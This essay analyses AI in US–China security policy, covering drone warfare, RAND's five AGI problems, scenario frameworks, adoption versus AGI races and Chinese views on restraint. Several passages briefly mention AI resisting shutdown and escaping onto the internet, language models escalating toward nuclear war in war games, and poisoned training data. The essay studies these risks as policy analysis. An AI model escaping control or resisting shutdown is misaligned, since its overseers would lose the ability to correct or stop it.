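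The Iranian case therefore supports the commanders' warning that American forces are poorly prepared to defend against cheap weapons. It gives less support to Schmidt's claim, in Axios' *U.S. not ready for era of robotic, AI world wars* (2023), that drones can replace tanks, artillery and mortars. Milley and Schmidt also expected cheap drones to make attacking easier. They have for raids on ships and oil terminals, but Schmidt now describes the front line as a no-man's-land where drones can hit anything that moves, which makes it harder for an army to advance.

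Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment said the American military was better at using software than robots. Its Maven system was speeding up targeting in Iran, but they doubted the Pentagon could transform itself soon, especially by putting AI into physical autonomous systems. Milley and Schmidt's 2024 statement that the military had "not yet embraced" AI is therefore out of date for targeting but still largely fair for drones.

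Schmidt calls the change the largest revolution in military affairs in history. In CFR's *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz prefers to avoid the word "revolution" and recalls similar talk in the 1990s about precision-guided weapons. In *Milley and Schmidt Consider Wars of the Future*, a column on their essay, Bay (2024) says the essay's main theme is not new. Horowitz and Bay are probably right, but the case for reform is stronger if generals have known about cheap drones for twenty years and still lack defenses against them.

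### Deception and escalation

Unlike a company automating a warehouse, a military faces an enemy who will try to fool its automated weapons. People can be fooled too, as NATO pilots were when they bombed fake tanks in Kosovo in 1999, but thousands of drones running the same software can all make the same mistake before anyone notices. Schmidt acknowledges this danger for nuclear weapons and wants humans to keep control of them. He fears a machine that works "exactly as designed, with bad data, and faster than anyone can stop it".

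For other weapons, Milley and Schmidt proposed in 2024 to keep AI under human command and test it continually in real-world conditions. Testing helps, but an enemy will look for tricks that the testers did not think of. Human command is also hard to maintain under the jamming Schmidt describes, because a drone that has lost its link cannot receive orders. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) approaches automation through the institutions that use it, and the same technology can be much safer in some institutions than in others. For example, a navy might let autonomous mines attack anything in a closed strait during an invasion but forbid the same mines in a busy shipping lane.

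Speed could also turn a small clash into a war. Milley and Schmidt cited war games in which models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic tended to escalate more suddenly than human players, even to nuclear war. They hoped that US-China talks on AI, which had begun in Geneva in May 2024, would lead to limits. That year Schmidt and Allison also supported a ban on weapons that strike without human approval. By 2026 Schmidt was more pessimistic. He told Gardels that if one side's drones need permission for every shot and the other's do not, the more careful side risks losing, and that democracies probably could not keep requiring permission for long. He meant this as a warning and compared it to poison gas in World War I, which armies used despite having promised not to.

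The comparison with gas offers more hope than he suggests. In 1925 governments signed a ban on its use, and the main armies in Europe did not use it against each other on the battlefield in World War II. Each side feared retaliation, and gas rarely won battles. Autonomous drones may well win battles, so restraint would be harder to maintain.

Danzig's proposal itself risks escalation. A government that finds an American exploit in its power grid or missile command cannot easily tell whether the exploit is meant for spying, deterrence or an imminent attack. Husain expected the next war between major powers to begin with cyberattacks that machines start and control. Even a president who kept sole authority over nuclear weapons could have very little time to think if each side's software had been attacking the other's networks for an hour.

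## Planning for AGI without betting on a date

Danzig would fix today's problems first. Analysts at RAND and several former officials want the government to plan for an AGI crisis as well, though they don't claim to know when or whether AGI will arrive.

In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd explain the reasoning behind a research program that RAND began in December 2023. They concede that AGI's timing, technical route and consequences are uncertain. But they accept AI that replaces or exceeds human abilities as a "technically credible possibility", because a country that assumed otherwise might be "intellectually bankrupt" when AGI arrived. A workshop described in *AI National Security Scenarios* similarly concluded that governments must prepare for a full range of outcomes, including AGI or superintelligence within five years.

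This is the same reasoning that leads people to buy fire insurance without forecasting when their house will burn. It is very persuasive when preparation is cheap, as it is when a few dozen officials write plans. For more expensive preparations, the date matters. New power plants that take ten years to build would not help in a crisis three years away, and an emergency program started now would waste a great deal of money if AGI is thirty years off.

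### RAND's five problems

Mitre and Predd published their list of "five hard national security problems" in February 2025, and Mitre presented it to the Senate the following month. They define AGI as human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks.

1. AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive "wonder weapon". Mitre's example is a cyberattack so effective that the victim cannot launch one in return.
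2. AGI might change what makes a country powerful. Mitre mentions the contest between forces that hide and forces that search for them. A navy that relies on hidden submarines would suffer if AGI favored the searchers.
3. AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" to people without expertise, for instance by explaining each step of writing virulent malware.
4. AGI might become an actor in its own right. A system that was very good at programming could escape onto the internet and resist being turned off.
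5. The race for AGI might cause a war. A government that misread a rival's progress could attack to prevent a breakthrough that was never close.

Preparing for a wonder weapon is different from preparing for a broad change in power. The first country to get a wonder weapon would have the advantage, so a government worried about one would fund frontier research. But Mitre, citing Michael Horowitz's work on military innovation, told the senators that adopting a technology has historically mattered more than inventing it. A country could invent the technology first and still lose ground because its armed forces couldn't use it.

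Mitre stressed in a June 2025 talk that solving one problem can also make another worse. Rushing to build a wonder weapon would alarm rivals and make war more likely. Putting AGI in every office and barracks would help a country adapt, but would also give many more people the chance to misuse it.

Mitre offered the list to check whether the Pentagon's next National Defense Strategy dealt with AGI. It works well for that, because a strategy with no plan for an AI that escapes its developers would have an obvious gap. It doesn't tell officials how to divide money among the five problems. Its best feature is that some of the problems don't depend on AGI arriving. For example, governments could go to war over AGI just because they believe a rival is about to build it.

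### Preparing for the crisis

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd use history to make the case for planning. The September 11 attacks overturned George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad. The Arab revolutions pulled Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope of a "stable and predictable" relationship with Moscow. Chorev and Predd argue that officials could see many of the forces behind these events but mostly didn't plan for the worst outcomes.

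Ukraine is better evidence for planning than they suggest. Sullivan's staff began preparing responses to a Russian invasion in late 2021, months ahead, and the United States and its allies imposed heavy sanctions within days of the attack. The plans didn't prevent the war, but they made the response much faster.

The essay is less pessimistic than its title suggests. Chorev and Predd want leaders to debate AI strategies with humility and be ready to change their plans if AI causes a crisis this decade, or even during the current presidential term, but they don't ask officials to believe the worst forecast. In the meantime, they want Washington to prepare for difficult tradeoffs and take practical steps that reduce the risks and make the country more competitive. They expect some ideas that look infeasible now to seem obvious in hindsight.

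Mitre wanted plans for a loss of control over an AI system and for a technological surprise that puts China ahead. He also wanted officials to understand the current technology and military operators to experiment with it on networks with enough compute. Both would improve the plans, since people who have never used a system are poor judges of what it might do in a crisis.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on one scenario from RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises. Each exercise presents an acute crisis for American national or economic security that is also a sign of where AI is heading. In a discussion led by someone playing the national security adviser, participants have to handle the emergency and work out what it implies about the next few years, which real officials would probably struggle to do at the same time.

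In Mitre's example, a company announces a model equivalent to a million top programmers. A plan for that event would have to settle whether the president can delay the release and on what legal authority, who will test the model, which allies to warn, and whether to tell Beijing anything. Officials can answer most of these questions now with little time or money. Researchers at RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* program likewise find that the tools and plans needed in a crisis must exist long before it. They also look for "no regret" investments, which benefit a society whether or not the danger appears.

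### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

Crisis plans don't settle whether to adopt long-term policies such as restricting chip exports or financing a national laboratory. In their Foreign Affairs essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) argue that every confident position on such policies rests on hidden assumptions about the future. To expose these assumptions, they ask three questions, each with two possible answers.

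The first question is whether AI will reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself. The alternative is "bounded and jagged" progress, which is impressive in some fields, poor in others, and eventually hits limits, at least for a while. The second question is whether catching up with a breakthrough is easy or hard. Rivals might steal a model's weights or train a cheaper model to imitate it, but might be unable to reproduce the chips, data and expertise behind it. The third is whether China is racing to the frontier or concentrating on using AI and copying American advances later.

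Together the answers produce eight worlds, and the right policy can differ greatly among them. If superintelligence is possible, catching up is hard and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman think the United States might have to consider a new Manhattan Project, possibly with expanded use of the Defense Production Act, which gives the president broad authority over industry. The United States would also tighten export controls as far as it could enforce them and protect data centers from theft and sabotage. It would still need to work with Beijing to prevent a loss of control over AI, perhaps through an agreement to limit development, though they expect any such agreement to be fragile.

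Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would object that this crash program would provoke sabotage. Sullivan is more hopeful about managing the rivalry. He told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the Biden administration's approach, to "compete like hell" while using intensive diplomacy to prevent conflict, could withstand even very powerful AI.

If the technology is the same but China isn't racing, the United States would be alone at the frontier. It could slow down to let safety work keep pace, without waiting for Beijing to agree. It would still guard its models and stop China from buying the intellectual property of failed AI companies. Its main task would be to persuade other countries to trust it with so much power.

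In a third scenario, superintelligence arrives and China is racing, but breakthroughs are easy to copy. A single national laboratory would provide little security, because rivals would soon have whatever it built. Sullivan and Feldman would keep up research spending but put more effort into resilience, such as better defenses against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Chip controls would be nearly useless if China had developed its own alternative, though they might still slow China down if it was relying on stolen models. A deal with Beijing might be easier to reach here than in the all-out race, since both governments would fear terrorists getting the same technology.

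If AI progress is bounded, catching up is hard and China is racing, they expect a grinding contest with lower stakes. The United States would invest steadily in research, robotics and advanced manufacturing, but it wouldn't need an emergency effort.

Sullivan and Feldman list priorities that hold in most of the worlds they describe: compute and the energy to run it, robotics and advanced manufacturing, basic research, skilled people, risk management, the spread of American AI abroad, and cooperation with allies. Their relative importance varies between worlds. Spreading AI abroad matters most when rivals can copy breakthroughs quickly, because the systems a country adopts first may shape which ones it uses later.

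### How likely is the all-out race?

Sullivan and Feldman recommend thinking about each question in probabilities. An illustrative calculation, with invented numbers, shows why the questions can't be treated separately. Suppose officials put the chance of superintelligence at 50 percent, the chance that catching up is hard at 40 percent, and the chance that China races at 50 percent. If the three are independent, the chance of the all-out race is

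0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10, or 10 percent.

Whether superintelligence is possible, whether catching up is hard, and whether China will race are probably not independent questions. If superintelligence is possible, catching up is more likely to be hard, because an AI that improves itself could pull away from its imitators. Sullivan and Feldman say that Beijing will decide whether to race partly by judging how fast AI is improving and how hard it is to catch up, and that China would probably start racing overnight if the United States reached superintelligence.

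Suppose, then, that catching up is hard in 60 percent of futures where superintelligence is possible but only 20 percent of those where progress is bounded. The average is still 40 percent. Suppose also that when superintelligence is possible, China races 80 percent of the time if catching up is hard and 50 percent if it is easy. When progress is bounded, those figures fall to 40 and 30 percent. China still races half the time overall, but the chance of the all-out race is now 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 24 percent.

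| AI progress | Catching up | China | If independent | If linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | 10% | 24% |
| Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | 10% | 6% |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | 15% | 10% |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | 15% | 10% |
| Bounded | Hard | Racing | 10% | 4% |
| Bounded | Hard | Not racing | 10% | 6% |
| Bounded | Easy | Racing | 15% | 12% |
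| Bounded | Easy | Not racing | 15% | 28% |

The all-out race is now more than twice as likely, and the calmest world is also much more likely, even though an official asked each of the three questions alone would give the same answers as before. These two opposite worlds now have a combined probability of 52 percent, up from 25 percent, so a compromise designed for something in between would fit less often.

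Difficulty could instead discourage Beijing from racing. Kyle Chan said in written testimony to the House select committee on China in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and the country's AI industry were focused more on efficiency, adoption and robotics than on AGI. Chan attributed this partly to limited access to compute and capital. In that case, the 80 percent in the example might be only 20 percent, and the all-out race would have a 6 percent chance.

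American policy affects the answers too. Tighter chip controls make it harder for China to catch up, but they could either discourage it from racing or convince it that it has to race. Because policy changes the odds of each world, officials can't choose the best policy for each one and then wait to see which arrives.

### Planning for a Chinese lead

In *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026), Jacob Stokes, who was on Vice President Biden's national security staff, supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks what would happen between the United States and China. He makes no judgment about whether or when AGI will emerge.

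Stokes finds that the first country to build AGI would not automatically dominate its rival. It would have to turn the technology into power, and AGI would have to do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. He sees five ways in which AGI could shift the balance: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and wider political effects. Loss of control stands out because it could hurt the country that was ahead.

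Stokes divides the future into four phases: the United States and China are both pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. In the second phase, an American president would have to decide whether to stop China. Stokes considers increasingly risky options, from diplomacy and faster American development to espionage and cyber operations, according to Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026). The last is bombing data centers, which Stokes called the most dangerous option, according to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*.

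Stokes wants an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene, but he does not recommend an attack. He also wants preparations to reverse engineer or steal Chinese AGI if China gets it first. He wants AGI on the agenda of talks with Beijing, and a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems.

Tracking is the most useful of these because every other decision depends on it. But according to Il Quotidiano del Sud, Stokes, like Kissinger, finds AI harder to monitor than a nuclear program in many ways. Chinese intentions are also unclear. Stokes describes China's approach as a messy mix in which AGI is becoming more important but is not the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley. In its latest five-year plan, the Chinese government speaks only of exploring paths toward AGI. An American exercise that began with a secret Chinese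 crash program would give participants good practice for an unlikely case, but might lead them to think it was likely.

### What two rival administrations could agree on

Much of this agenda does not depend on AGI, as Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan show in their May 2026 New York Times essay, *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough*. Ball advised Trump's White House on AI policy, and Buchanan advised Biden's White House on AI (AI Law Wiki, 2026). They argue that AI already poses risks to national security and that the government lacks a strong plan and a sense of urgency. They expect AI systems to keep improving and to help researchers design more powerful ones.

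They overstate how far AI has come when they write that systems could "barely put together coherent paragraphs" at the start of Biden's presidency. The NSCAI was already describing machines that wrote almost like humans in January 2021, when Biden took office. But progress since then has been fast enough to support their argument without the exaggeration.

Ball and Buchanan recommend tighter export controls on advanced chips and mandatory safety audits for frontier models. In Sullivan and Feldman's framework, the audits look like the safer choice. An audit can catch a dangerous model whether or not China is racing, while chip controls lose most of their value if China can make good enough chips of its own. The audits would apply to OpenAI, which Ball joined the following month (Page, 2026, *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*).

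### Objections

A government can use a list of scenarios to put off a decision. Sullivan and Feldman's priorities for most scenarios leave out few departments, so they give a budget official little help in deciding what to cut. The difficult choices are those where the best option depends on the scenario. Merging the leading American AI companies into one national project, for example, might help in an all-out race, but it would be nearly useless if rivals could copy its results, and it would be very hard to undo.

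Sullivan and Feldman propose choosing a base case and then testing policies against more dangerous alternatives, according to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's research group. This forces a choice, but an official who already wants a crash program can get one by choosing the all-out race as the base case. Frelinger and Mueller, by contrast, show that a plan can cover many futures and still give something up. They acknowledge that their strategy of resilience is not a way to win the race, because they put avoiding disaster and keeping later options open ahead of winning.

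Planning for the worst can also distort budgets. Suppose a $50 billion program would be useful only in an all-out race, where it would prevent a loss of $1 trillion. If the chance of that race is 10 percent, the expected benefit is $100 billion and the program is worth buying. At 4 percent, the expected benefit is $40 billion, less than the program costs. But nobody can put a reliable figure on the loss from lasting domination by a rival. If an advocate values it at $100 trillion, the program, like almost any other, would pay for itself even if the chance of an all-out race were one in 2,000.

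After September 11, Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly argued that the government should treat even a 1 percent chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon as a certainty when deciding how to respond. Critics later blamed such thinking for the invasion of Iraq. The rivalry with China creates a similar temptation. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America said that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. Groups that already worry about AGI also fund some of the thinking about it. The Future of Life Institute, for example, funded a report and workshop by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026).

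The objection is strong against expensive programs that are useful in only one scenario, but weak against crisis plans and exercises. Mitre, Chorev and Predd mostly ask for this cheaper kind of preparation. Stokes's exercise would also cost little, but Beijing might see a rehearsal for attacking its data centers as preparation for a real attack.

Finally, these frameworks may assume the concept of AGI that they supposedly leave open. In December 2025, CNAS published an essay calling for humility because no one knows whether AGI is possible. Eight months later, Stokes took AGI as a premise. That is a legitimate way to study consequences. He also warns that his phases might blur together if AGI does not arrive as a distinct, visible event. Futurism, as quoted by Azernews, was harsher, saying AGI "remains a fantasy" that could be used to justify preparing for war.

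*America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, makes a better version of the objection. It describes AI as a continuous technology with no single threshold that confers a decisive advantage. This is a problem for Sullivan and Feldman's first question because AI might improve steadily for decades without either rapidly outpacing humans or hitting a limit, and neither of their two answers describes that future well. They accept that each question could be a spectrum, but they write most of their policies for the extremes.

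RAND's five problems depend less on AGI arriving, since AI systems that teach people to write malware and frightened governments can do harm long before any system matches humans at most tasks. The crisis plans could avoid depending on AGI too if they were tied to particular abilities. Officials may argue for years about whether China has AGI, but they could agree much sooner that a Chinese model can break into most of the US Navy's networks.

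## The case for spreading today's AI instead of racing to AGI

The crisis planners want Washington to prepare for AI that may be decades away. Other former officials fear that the United States is neglecting the AI it already has while China uses similar systems in factories, shops and government offices.

The case for spreading today's AI starts from the idea that a technology strengthens a country only when people use it. In the Foreign Affairs essay *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan (2026) draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who studies how technologies spread through economies. Sullivan argues that inventions have to reach the whole economy and the armed forces before they produce lasting success, and he thinks the Soviet Union lost the Cold War's technological contest at this stage.

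Some invented figures show how much adoption can matter. If an American model makes its users 30 percent more productive but only 10 percent of workers use it, national output rises by about 3 percent. A Chinese model that makes its users only 20 percent more productive raises output by 8 percent if 40 percent of workers use it. With 10 percent adoption, the American model would have to make its users 80 percent more productive to match that.

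The same arithmetic shows when the argument fails. If AGI made each user ten times as productive, 10 percent adoption would raise output by 90 percent, and China's wider use of weaker models would matter little. An AI that did scientific research by itself might need very few users. The atomic bomb changed the balance of power in 1945 without spreading through the economy. The case for diffusion therefore depends on AI being more like electricity than the bomb, at least for the next several years.

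The figures usually cited to show that China is winning this contest exaggerate its lead in automation. China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, against about 34,000 in the United States, according to CFR. But by most estimates China has eight to ten times as many factory workers, so the two countries installed roughly the same number of robots per worker. Many industrial robots also just repeat programmed movements. China's industry ministry estimated that over 60 percent of large manufacturers would have adopted some form of AI by the end of 2025, but "some form" could mean one camera that checks for scratches.

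The military evidence is more worrying for Americans. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin notes that the Pentagon can take over 12 months to certify a model for classified work. He cites reports that American planners prepared the 2026 operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old. If those reports are right, ordinary customers had newer models than the military did, and a better frontier model would not have helped the planners.

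### How far the authors go

Schmidt and Xu published two essays in the New York Times in 2025. The first, published in May and excerpted in New Savanna's *The Middle Kingdom Rising* (2025), was about Chinese technology in general. They contrasted Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker that had delivered 135,000 electric cars the year before, with Apple, which spent $10 billion over a decade on a car and gave up. They wrote that "those who adopt and diffuse a technology the fastest win." In the second, published in August, they worried that Silicon Valley was alienating the public with its enthusiasm for AGI and overlooking useful things that existing AI could already do. Because they objected to the country being "solely fixated" on AGI, their argument leaves room to keep pursuing it.

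Shanahan made a similar case in an op-ed that CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, discussed together with Schmidt's. According to CSET, both men praised China for applying AI throughout society and thought the American pursuit of AGI through large language models was distracting companies from practical uses and other lines of research. Shanahan gained direct experience of AI adoption by overseeing Project Maven, the Pentagon's early effort to use AI on drone footage, and has since taken part in unofficial talks with Chinese counterparts, according to CNAS's *Jack Shanahan* (2026). *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), an op-ed republished by CNAS, goes further and dismisses AGI as an arbitrary term irrelevant to the main questions of national policy.

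Sullivan has the most detailed program. He writes that the contest with China "has no end date" and that being first to a breakthrough is not enough if others deploy it faster. He wants a mobilization like Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 Covid vaccine program, to make batteries and drones at home and put robots and AI into American factories. Small and midsize manufacturers would benefit most, since they often lack the money and expertise to modernize. The government would also help finance American cloud services and chips abroad, because Chinese firms already sell poorer countries packages of telecoms equipment, software and cheap loans.

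He also argues that safety doesn't slow adoption. Companies hesitate to use systems they don't trust, so standard tests before release could speed adoption up. This is plausible for hospitals and banks, where one bad failure can end a project, but less so for consumer chatbots, which spread very quickly without such tests.

Sullivan does not dismiss AGI. Months earlier, he and Feldman described a world in which the United States might need a new Manhattan Project to reach superintelligence. The race in that world has something close to a finish line, at least if the first country to reach superintelligence can keep its lead. *The Tech High Ground* reads more like a strategy for worlds where progress is gradual or easy to copy.

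In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl and Mitre don't choose between spreading today's AI and racing to AGI. Kahl was under secretary of defense for policy under Biden. He and Mitre count at least five races with China, including races to innovate, to bring AI into the economy and to bring it into national security agencies. Their approach is sensible, but they don't settle which race should get the money when a budget can't cover them all.

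Graylin, a technology executive who has held no senior government office, would change policy the most. He compares the rivalry to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In his view, the United States is chasing the stag, superintelligence, by itself while China collects hares. The game assumes that a lone hunter can't catch the stag, but nobody knows whether the United States could build superintelligence alone. If it can, pursuing superintelligence alone may be the winning strategy, which would support the race Graylin wants to avoid.

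### Schmidt's changes of emphasis

Schmidt has supported both sides of this argument, sometimes within months.

- **March 2025:** With Hendrycks and Wang, he treated superintelligence as near enough that rivals might sabotage each other's projects to prevent it.
- **May 2025:** With Xu, he wrote that the fastest adopters win.
- **Earlier in 2025 than the August essay:** In the Wall Street Journal, he predicted AI equal to the world's top scientists, "likely by the end of the decade." Programmable Mutter quotes him adding that such systems might eventually train on data they generated themselves, needing only electricity to advance.
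- **July 2025:** In Paris he described a "San Francisco Consensus" that AI would transform life within three to six years, according to Sadki, in *Eric Schmidt’s San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence*. That month he was also discussing the "natural limit" on superintelligence, reported Smith (2025), in *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech’s holy grail*.
- **August 2025:** With Xu, he wrote that "science has yet to find a clear path to building intelligence that surpasses humans."
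- **September 2025:** He said the United States had better "also" compete with China in everyday products such as consumer apps and robots, according to Buntz (2025), in *‘Don’t screw it up’*.
- **March 2026:** He said of recursive self-improvement, "It's not happening yet," in a talk transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). He also wanted the country to do whatever it took to win the AI race.
- **About May 2026:** He said that limits on China's access to chips had worked but were "largely beginning to not work," according to the transcript in Meaning in History's *AI Could Be Dangerous, So It's Best To Give Total Control*.
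- **October 2026:** He told a Norwegian podcast that if China was six months behind, the United States was already losing, because China gives its products away, as reported in Dünya's *Google'ın eski CEO'sundan yapay zeka uyarısı*.

The March 2026 talk is the most informative because Schmidt explained what he would count as real recursive self-improvement. A person would tell a system to start learning and discovering things, and it would report what it found. Having spent the previous week reviewing research on the subject, he said that laboratory tests worked in limited cases but scientists didn't agree on how to go further. By then, adherents of the San Francisco Consensus expected superintelligence within two to three years. Schmidt explained their reasoning at length but didn't adopt their date.

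### Explaining the changes

New evidence plausibly explains what Schmidt says about China. In September 2025 he told an audience that the Chinese were doing something "more different than I thought" and were "very focused on taking AI and applying it to everything." He had also seen the robotics companies in Shanghai. Xu had returned to China earlier that year, 19 months after Schmidt and Kissinger met its leaders, and she too came away with the impression that the country was quickly putting AI to use.

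His accounts of what he believed in May 2025 conflict, though. In that month's essay, he and Xu wrote that China was at parity or pulling ahead in several technologies, "notably at the A.I. frontier." A year later, he recalled thinking then that China was one to two years behind. He can hardly have believed both, so the case he was making probably shaped at least one of the statements.

New evidence is a weaker explanation of what he says about AGI. The passages that Programmable Mutter quotes from the August essay mention no failed experiment or disappointing model that would explain a loss of confidence since the Wall Street Journal article. The two statements are not strictly contradictory, because an AI could equal the best scientists without surpassing them. But they would leave readers with quite different expectations, since the Journal article described AGI as taking shape and the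 August essay said it was "uncertain how soon" anyone could achieve it.

Different co-authors may explain some of this. Hendrycks works on AI risks and Xu writes about Chinese technology, so their papers with Schmidt would likely differ in focus. But Schmidt repeated the argument about adoption by himself in September 2025 and October 2026, so it wasn't only Xu's.

His March 2026 talk at the Abundance Summit, a gathering of technology enthusiasts, also counts against the idea that he tells each audience what it wants to hear. He indulged them on programming, saying that AI could do everything he could do as a programmer, but told them that human-like agents within a year or two were beyond current science.

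The most convincing explanation is that Schmidt is mostly talking about different dangers. Superintelligence could be uncertain and still dangerous enough to justify a plan to deter it, while China could win foreign customers with cheap models that are not superintelligent. Believing both would explain roughly what he has written, except for his inconsistent dates. Officials who cite him for "the end of the decade" should also cite what he wrote that August.

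### What the change means for chip controls

Henry Farrell drew a larger conclusion in Programmable Mutter on the day the August essay appeared. He had earlier described a "New Washington Consensus," which he thought Schmidt had done more than anyone to shape. Its supporters believed that competition with China mattered most, AGI was close, whoever reached it first would probably win, and control of advanced chips was America's great advantage. Farrell counted Sullivan among them.

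The controls cost American companies sales, strained relations with Beijing, and gave China a reason to stop depending on American suppliers. Farrell cited Graham Webster's reporting in Wired that some Biden officials thought a self-improving system might be close, and guessed that this belief had mattered most. If the United States reached such a system first, the losses would be trivial beside the gains. But if AGI was a bad bet, Farrell wrote, "much of the rationale for this Consensus falls apart." He thought Schmidt was coming to that conclusion.

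The case for chip controls depends less on AGI than Farrell suggests, though he is right that their downsides are harder to justify if there is less to gain. Running AI for millions of users takes many chips too, so the controls can also slow China's adoption of AI. Sullivan's 2026 defense of the controls doesn't mention AGI. He argues that computing power speeds progress in almost every other field, and that relaxing the controls would mean "voluntarily surrendering" a decisive advantage. He would keep them narrow but strict, a policy he calls "small yard, high fence."

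Sullivan also denies that the controls drove China to develop its own chips, since Beijing had already made this a priority and spent heavily on it. Graylin answers that the controls have expanded to cover software, chemicals and manufacturing equipment, and that this has sped China up. Both could be right. Graylin reports that even after Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing made its companies get approval to buy it. A government that turns down useful chips must want independence badly. This supports Sullivan's view of Beijing's motives, but it also means the controls give Washington less leverage than they once did.

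Schmidt's criticism differs from Farrell's. He was "strongly in favor" of the controls, but complained in 2026 that China was getting around them. In May he attributed this to engineers who wrote clever software for weaker Chinese chips. In October he said Chinese companies were also getting banned chips through smuggling or theft, and training their models on the answers of Western ones. The difference matters for policy because customs officers can act against smuggling but can't stop engineers from writing good software.

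### Whether China has chosen diffusion

Schmidt and Xu wrote that China was "far less concerned" than the United States with building AI that surpasses humans. CSET objected that China, though ahead in spreading AI through society, has "by no means de-emphasized" its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI. China is trying several technical routes at once. Some of its laboratories build large language models like the American ones, while other researchers work on brain-inspired AI, systems that connect brains to computers, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world.

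Embodied AI is the most serious problem for the diffusion argument, because deploying it can also be a way to pursue AGI. Several leading Chinese scientists consider it the most likely route to an early form of AGI. A robot in a warehouse gets constant feedback from real objects and can share what it learns with other robots. If these scientists are right, a country that fills its warehouses with these robots is also doing AGI research, and an American official who sees only a contest over productivity will underestimate that country's progress.

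Other analysts find little sign that AGI is Beijing's priority. According to AEI, an American think tank, some delegates called for an AGI "moonshot" at one year's Two Sessions, the joint annual meetings of China's legislature and main political advisory body. A year later, AEI reported, most saw AGI as a distant goal with little bearing on China's economy. The Wire China found no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-style AGI project and said the government was instead promoting AI adoption through its AI+ Initiative. Xi has said little about AGI and wants the industry "strongly oriented toward applications," according to a press report relayed by OODA Loop.

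These replies mostly concern how much China is spending and what its leaders emphasize, while CSET was writing about whether the research exists. A government can fund several small AGI programs and still put most of its effort into factories. The evidence fits that description fairly well, but not the simpler story that America is pursuing AGI while China concentrates on practical uses of AI.

CSET agrees with Schmidt and Shanahan that American companies rely too heavily on language models. It wants the United States to copy China by trying several approaches and backing them with national resources. That would broaden American AGI research, so CSET's argument is a reason to spend more on robotics but not to give up on AGI.

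### Wang's version of the argument

In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Schmidt's co-author on the deterrence paper, published an essay that partly supports both sides. Wang, who now leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory, bought a newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling President Trump that America "Must Win the AI War," Transformer reported. According to The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, he thinks the scientific problems of making AI more capable are probably solved, which is almost the reverse of what Schmidt and Xu wrote in August 2025. His main evidence was a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, that a mathematician produced with Anthropic's Claude. Independent mathematicians reportedly consider the proof almost certainly valid.

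Wang says the remaining obstacles to superintelligence are specialized know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. Companies face much the same obstacles when they adopt existing AI. A hospital does this kind of plumbing when it connects a model to its records and teaches it the staff's procedures. If Wang is right, wide adoption and the pursuit of superintelligence need many of the same things, so a country that is slow at one may also be slow at the other.

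ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that he also passed on a proposal from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that all laboratories use the vast majority of their compute to serve people and customers rather than for recursive self-improvement. Diffusion would then also serve safety, because chips used to serve customers aren't being used to train a successor. But revenue from customers also pays for more chips. If a laboratory cut the share of its compute used for self-improvement from 100% to 20%, then grew its total compute tenfold, it would be using twice as much compute for self-improvement as before.

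## Chinese former officials and the case for US–China restraint

The retired Chinese officials Fu Ying and Zhou Bo have presented their views on AI to foreign audiences. Fu, who was vice minister of foreign affairs and ambassador to Britain, is the founding chair of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Zhou, a former senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), is a fellow there. Neither predicts when AGI will arrive, and both write more about weapons and US–China relations.

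### Fu Ying on weapons and rivalry

*Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020), published in Noema magazine, consists of an essay by Fu and another by John Allen, the retired Marine general who had predicted hyperwar. Fu thought a total ban on AI weapons would be hard to agree on and that militarization was "all but inevitable". She wanted countries to bring AI weapons within existing international law instead.

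She feared that such weapons might hit unintended targets, and that machines lack human intuition and responsibility. Her most original worry was that another country could contaminate the data used to train a reconnaissance system, and that commanders might then move their forces in response to a threat that did not exist.

The Chinese side proposed grading weapons on five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated, much as engineers grade self-driving cars. Negotiators could then discuss how much human control each level needs. But the grades would be hard to enforce because a software update could move a drone from the third level to the fifth without changing how it looks.

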